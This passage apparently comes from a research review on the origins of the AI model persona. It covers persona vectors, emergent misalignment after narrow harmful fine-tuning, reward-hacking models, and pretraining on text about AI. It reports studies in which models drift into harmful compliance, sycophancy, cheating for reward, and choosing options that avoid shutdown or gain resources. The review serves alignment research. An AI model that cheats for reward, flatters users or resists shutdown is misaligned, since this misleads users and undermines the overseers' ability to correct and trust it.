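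They then looked for the directions in which the roles differed most. The leading direction was very similar in all three models. Bards, ghosts and other theatrical characters lay towards one end, and evaluators, reviewers and consultants towards the other. The models' ordinary assistant behaviour lay close to the extreme of the consultants' end. On this basis, the researchers defined an Assistant Axis:

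axis = (mean activation as the default assistant) − (mean activation across the other roles).

In the first of two tests for the assistant's character before post-training, the base version of Gemma 2 27B read role-played answers that the tuned version had written. The main directions separating the roles were nearly identical in the two versions. This shows that a base model distinguishes characters in text much as a tuned model does, but not that it would produce the assistant unprompted.

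The second test is more convincing. The researchers took the axis from tuned Gemma and Llama models and added it to the activations of the base versions while they completed phrases such as "My job is to" and "I would describe myself as". Steering towards the assistant end led to more completions about being a therapist or consultant, or about being friendly, kind or helpful, and fewer that mentioned a religious or spiritual purpose. Lu and colleagues conclude that the axis comes mainly from helpful human characters in the base model and acquires other associations, such as being an AI, in post-training.

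This is good evidence that base models represent something like a helpful professional. But consultants and therapists are distinct, though related, characters, and the researchers describe the assistant as an amalgamation of many archetypes. The evidence therefore supports recombination of existing characters at least as well as selection of a single one. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) gives a similar account, in which post-training forms the assistant from fragments of many speakers, and the assistant may inherit values that nobody intended.

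Post-training fixes the assistant character only loosely. In simulated conversations, the tuned models stayed near the assistant end of the axis when discussing coding and writing, but moved away from it when talking with emotionally vulnerable users or discussing the philosophy of AI. Models that had moved away were more likely to answer harmful questions, though this depended on the role they took on, since the angel and demon roles were about equally far from the assistant.

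Individual traits appear very early. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) looked for directions for evil, sycophancy, impoliteness and humour in OLMo 3 7B. A base model can't simply be told to act evil, so they described a character called Alex who meant to cause harm, and had the model continue the story after Alex found a neighbour's wallet. Useful directions appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining, although humour had barely emerged by the end. Directions from the base model also steered the tuned model. Supervised fine-tuning weakened only impoliteness, and preference training then weakened evil and sycophancy.

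The researchers see this as support for the view that post-training brings out existing characters. However, each direction represents one trait, so a developer who turned down evil and rudeness and left humour alone would be adjusting individual traits rather than choosing a character. The same reservation applies to *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026), which found that the components behind agreement with a user's stated opinion already exist in the Llama 3.1 8B base model. The ten strongest components had more than twice the effect after post-training.

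### Narrow training that changes conduct broadly

Stronger evidence for whole characters comes from training that makes assistants worse. Betley and colleagues (2025), who ran the insecure-code experiment, called the broad malice it produced "emergent misalignment."

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), OpenAI's follow-up, found the same effect after training on wrong answers in many other fields, and after reinforcement learning. It also occurred in models without safety training, so undoing that training can't be the whole explanation. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations into features that are easier to interpret. One feature, which they call a "toxic persona", had an especially strong effect on behaviour. Strengthening it made the model misbehave, and suppressing it reduced the misbehaviour. A little further training on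 harmless examples also reversed the effect, even when the examples were unrelated to ethics.

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found that harmful fine-tuning of four open models strengthened persona features related to sarcasm, deception and manipulation, and weakened those related to safety and to being an assistant. Steering ordinary models with single features raised their rate of misaligned responses to as much as 62%. The researchers also searched a million web documents from an open pretraining corpus for text that matched the features, and found recurring stories of villains and domination.

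Researchers who find a pattern in a misaligned model can wrongly conclude that it was there before the model was misaligned. To avoid this mistake, *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) identifies a set of persona directions before training any misaligned model, and compares that set with random sets of the same size. This strengthens the evidence that the bad training uses an existing structure.

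A single feature is also a very small input. By a rough calculation that leaves out the work of finding the feature, picking one from 65,536 would take only 16 bits, far fewer than a description of a character needs. If strengthening one feature changes how a model answers on many subjects, the details must come from the model. This is a much better argument for selection than URIAL's thousand-token prompt. But these studies mostly measure how often responses are harmful, not whether the villain keeps the same aims and history across conversations. A general inclination to harm people, closely tied to sarcasm and deceit, would produce much the same results.

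*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) suggests a rival explanation, that harmful fine-tuning also damages a model's ability to keep characters apart. Some of the bad behaviour would then come from this damage and not from a malicious character replacing the usual assistant. The paper proposes testing this by training on harmful examples while forcing the model to preserve the questionnaire answers it gives when playing other characters. If the assistant still turned malicious while the other characters stayed distinct, collapse would not be necessary for the effect.

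*Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) describes an experiment in which MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found broad misalignment in a model that had learned to cheat for reward. Training on documents that broke the association between such cheating and bad character removed the broader misalignment. Both the selection view and the recombination of correlated traits predict this result. On the selection view, cheating is evidence of bad character only if the model has learned to associate the two.

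### Chatbot text in pretraining data

Most of the models in these studies were pretrained after the release of ChatGPT, so a base model that refuses politely or readily takes the role of assistant may have learned to do so from transcripts of tuned models. Developers also add such material on purpose. Alibaba reported that Qwen2's pretraining data included synthetic text from earlier Qwen models and high-quality instruction data, as commenters on the refusal study noted. Google filtered unsafe text out of Gemma 2's pretraining corpus, which could also make refusals more common by removing examples of people complying with dangerous requests.

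Šekrst counted how often typical chatbot phrases occur in two public pretraining corpora and in OLMo 2's post-training data. The Pile, Pythia's pretraining corpus, predates widespread chatbot transcripts. Dolma v1.7 is more recent and serves as a substitute for OLMo 2's slightly different pretraining mixture. The table gives occurrences per billion tokens.

| Phrase | The Pile | Dolma v1.7 | Supervised fine-tuning data | Preference data |
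|---|---|---|---|---|
| "as an AI language model" | 0 | 0.28 | 2,664 | 4,907 |
| "I am an AI" | 0.25 | 0.69 | 508 | 758 |
| "I don't have feelings" | 2.36 | 2.94 | 175 | 203 |

The first phrase occurs only about 730 times in 2.6 trillion tokens of Dolma. Šekrst had expected OLMo to learn the standard denial of feelings during pretraining, but the probability it assigned to that denial stayed flat throughout. OLMo's base version did call itself an AI in 1.8% of continuations, compared with 0.15% for Pythia, though the two models differ in other ways too.

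Contamination therefore doesn't automatically give a base model a chatbot's identity. But the counts may understate contamination, because a chatbot's recipe or explanation usually contains none of these phrases and can still teach a model how assistants write and what they consider helpful. The Dolma figures are also a poor guide to a corpus to which developers have deliberately added millions of instruction examples.

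### Models too old to know about chatbots

Some researchers avoid the problem by training only on old text. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) pretrained TypewriterLM, a 7-billion-parameter model, on 54 billion tokens of English published between 1700 and 1913. They then built a historical counterpart to LIMA's dataset, with 1,000 examples whose answers use only words from an old source passage and a short list of function words. A modern Claude model wrote the instructions, and people checked them for anachronisms.

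GPT-4o mini preferred TypewriterLM's answers to those of GPT-1900, another historical model, in 46.5% of comparisons on 376 suitable prompts. GPT-1900 had learned from answers that a modern model wrote freely, so old prose taught a model to answer about as well as modern chatbot prose did, although GPT-1900 was less than half the size of TypewriterLM. Neither model is a strong assistant. GPT-1900 followed 15.4% of instructions that a program can check, under the strict standard.

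These results fit the finding that people's answers alone can teach instruction following, and they show that a model can learn it without chatbot text in pretraining. They don't show that a base model whose training text ends in 1913 could portray a modern assistant's character, because Luo and colleagues tested knowledge and obedience to instructions, not honesty, refusals or self-description. They also warn that modern social values might have leaked into the training text without their noticing. They checked for leaks by asking about historical events, but a model that can't recall the First World War could still have absorbed a modern editor's opinions.

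A larger model allows a more direct test. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931. According to talkie-lm's *talkie 13b*, the developers taught it to converse using examples from etiquette manuals, letter-writing guides and encyclopedias instead of modern chat transcripts. A modern model then judged its answers during preference training, which could have introduced present-day preferences. The base version has had no such training. The developers have also released a model with the same architecture and amount of training computation, but trained on modern text.

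### Changing what pretraining says about AI

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained four models of 6.9 billion parameters, varying the text about AI systems and keeping the rest of pretraining almost the same. They trained one on ordinary web text and another on the same text with most discussion of AI filtered out. They trained the other two on the unfiltered text plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, showing AI systems in high-stakes situations. The AI systems behaved badly in one model's documents and well in the other's.

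The researchers then told each base model that it was an AI assistant and gave it 4,174 dilemmas with two options. The misaligned option typically helped the AI avoid shutdown, gain resources or preserve its goals. The synthetic documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the dilemmas, and none were written for the other 1,503. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned option.

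| Pretraining text about AI | Questions with related documents | Questions without |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Bad behaviour added | 51% | 40% |
| Good behaviour added | 9% | 6% |

The experiment in the last row is the clearest demonstration so far that pretraining can give a model a disposition that a few words then bring out. The phrase "AI assistant" doesn't itself imply that a model should accept being shut down. The model also showed the disposition on questions for which the researchers had generated no documents, though these still concerned similar risks. The experiment doesn't show that the model learned a whole character, which would require it to pick up unrelated tastes or habits along with the good behaviour.

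The filtered model was trained on very little text about AI, yet it chose the aligned option in 69% of the first group of questions and 78% of the second. It presumably learned some of this behaviour from writing about assistants, employees and decent conduct in general. It might also have learned from multiple-choice exercises which option sounds like the right answer. The unfiltered model did worse, perhaps because people have written so many stories and warnings about dangerous AI. Its score of 45% is close to chance and suggests no strong disposition either way, although an average can hide strong preferences on individual questions.

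These differences partly survived post-training. After identical fine-tuning and preference training, and with a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the model trained on text about good AI systems chose the misaligned option 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary web text. But the model trained on text about bad AI systems, which had been worse than the ordinary one before post-training, ended up better than it. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for post-training to target.

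### What contamination does to the argument

Chatbot text in pretraining data makes the selection view more likely to be true of recent models, because it makes an assistant's character more probable before post-training. Suppose transcripts and instruction data raise the probability of an assistant much like ChatGPT from one in a billion to one in a thousand. Selecting it would then take about 10 bits instead of 30. A base model trained on many conversations with assistants may well have learned a particular assistant's manners, refusals and self-description as a unit.

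Later base models were trained on web text that included conversations with early assistants, which weakens the claim that the assistant's character came from human writing. OpenAI's labelers and researchers had shaped those early assistants, so a base model that turns into a polite assistant after three examples may be reproducing a character that another developer's post-training created. Post-training the later model would then select a character it had already learned, but that character would have originated in the earlier post-training. *The persona selection model* recommends deliberately adding positive AI archetypes to the training data, and a character learned from those would also come largely from developers.

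Older models therefore provide better evidence about where the assistant's character comes from, though that evidence is limited. LLaMA 1 refused some harmful requests, Pythia did so less often, and a model whose training data ends in 1913 can learn to answer questions. These behaviors are parts of an assistant's character, but nobody in these studies has found the whole character in a model that had never read about chatbots. Researchers could search for it more fairly by giving the base models of both versions of talkie the same short cue, with no list of traits, and comparing what they refuse, which values they act on, and whether those stay the same across conversations.
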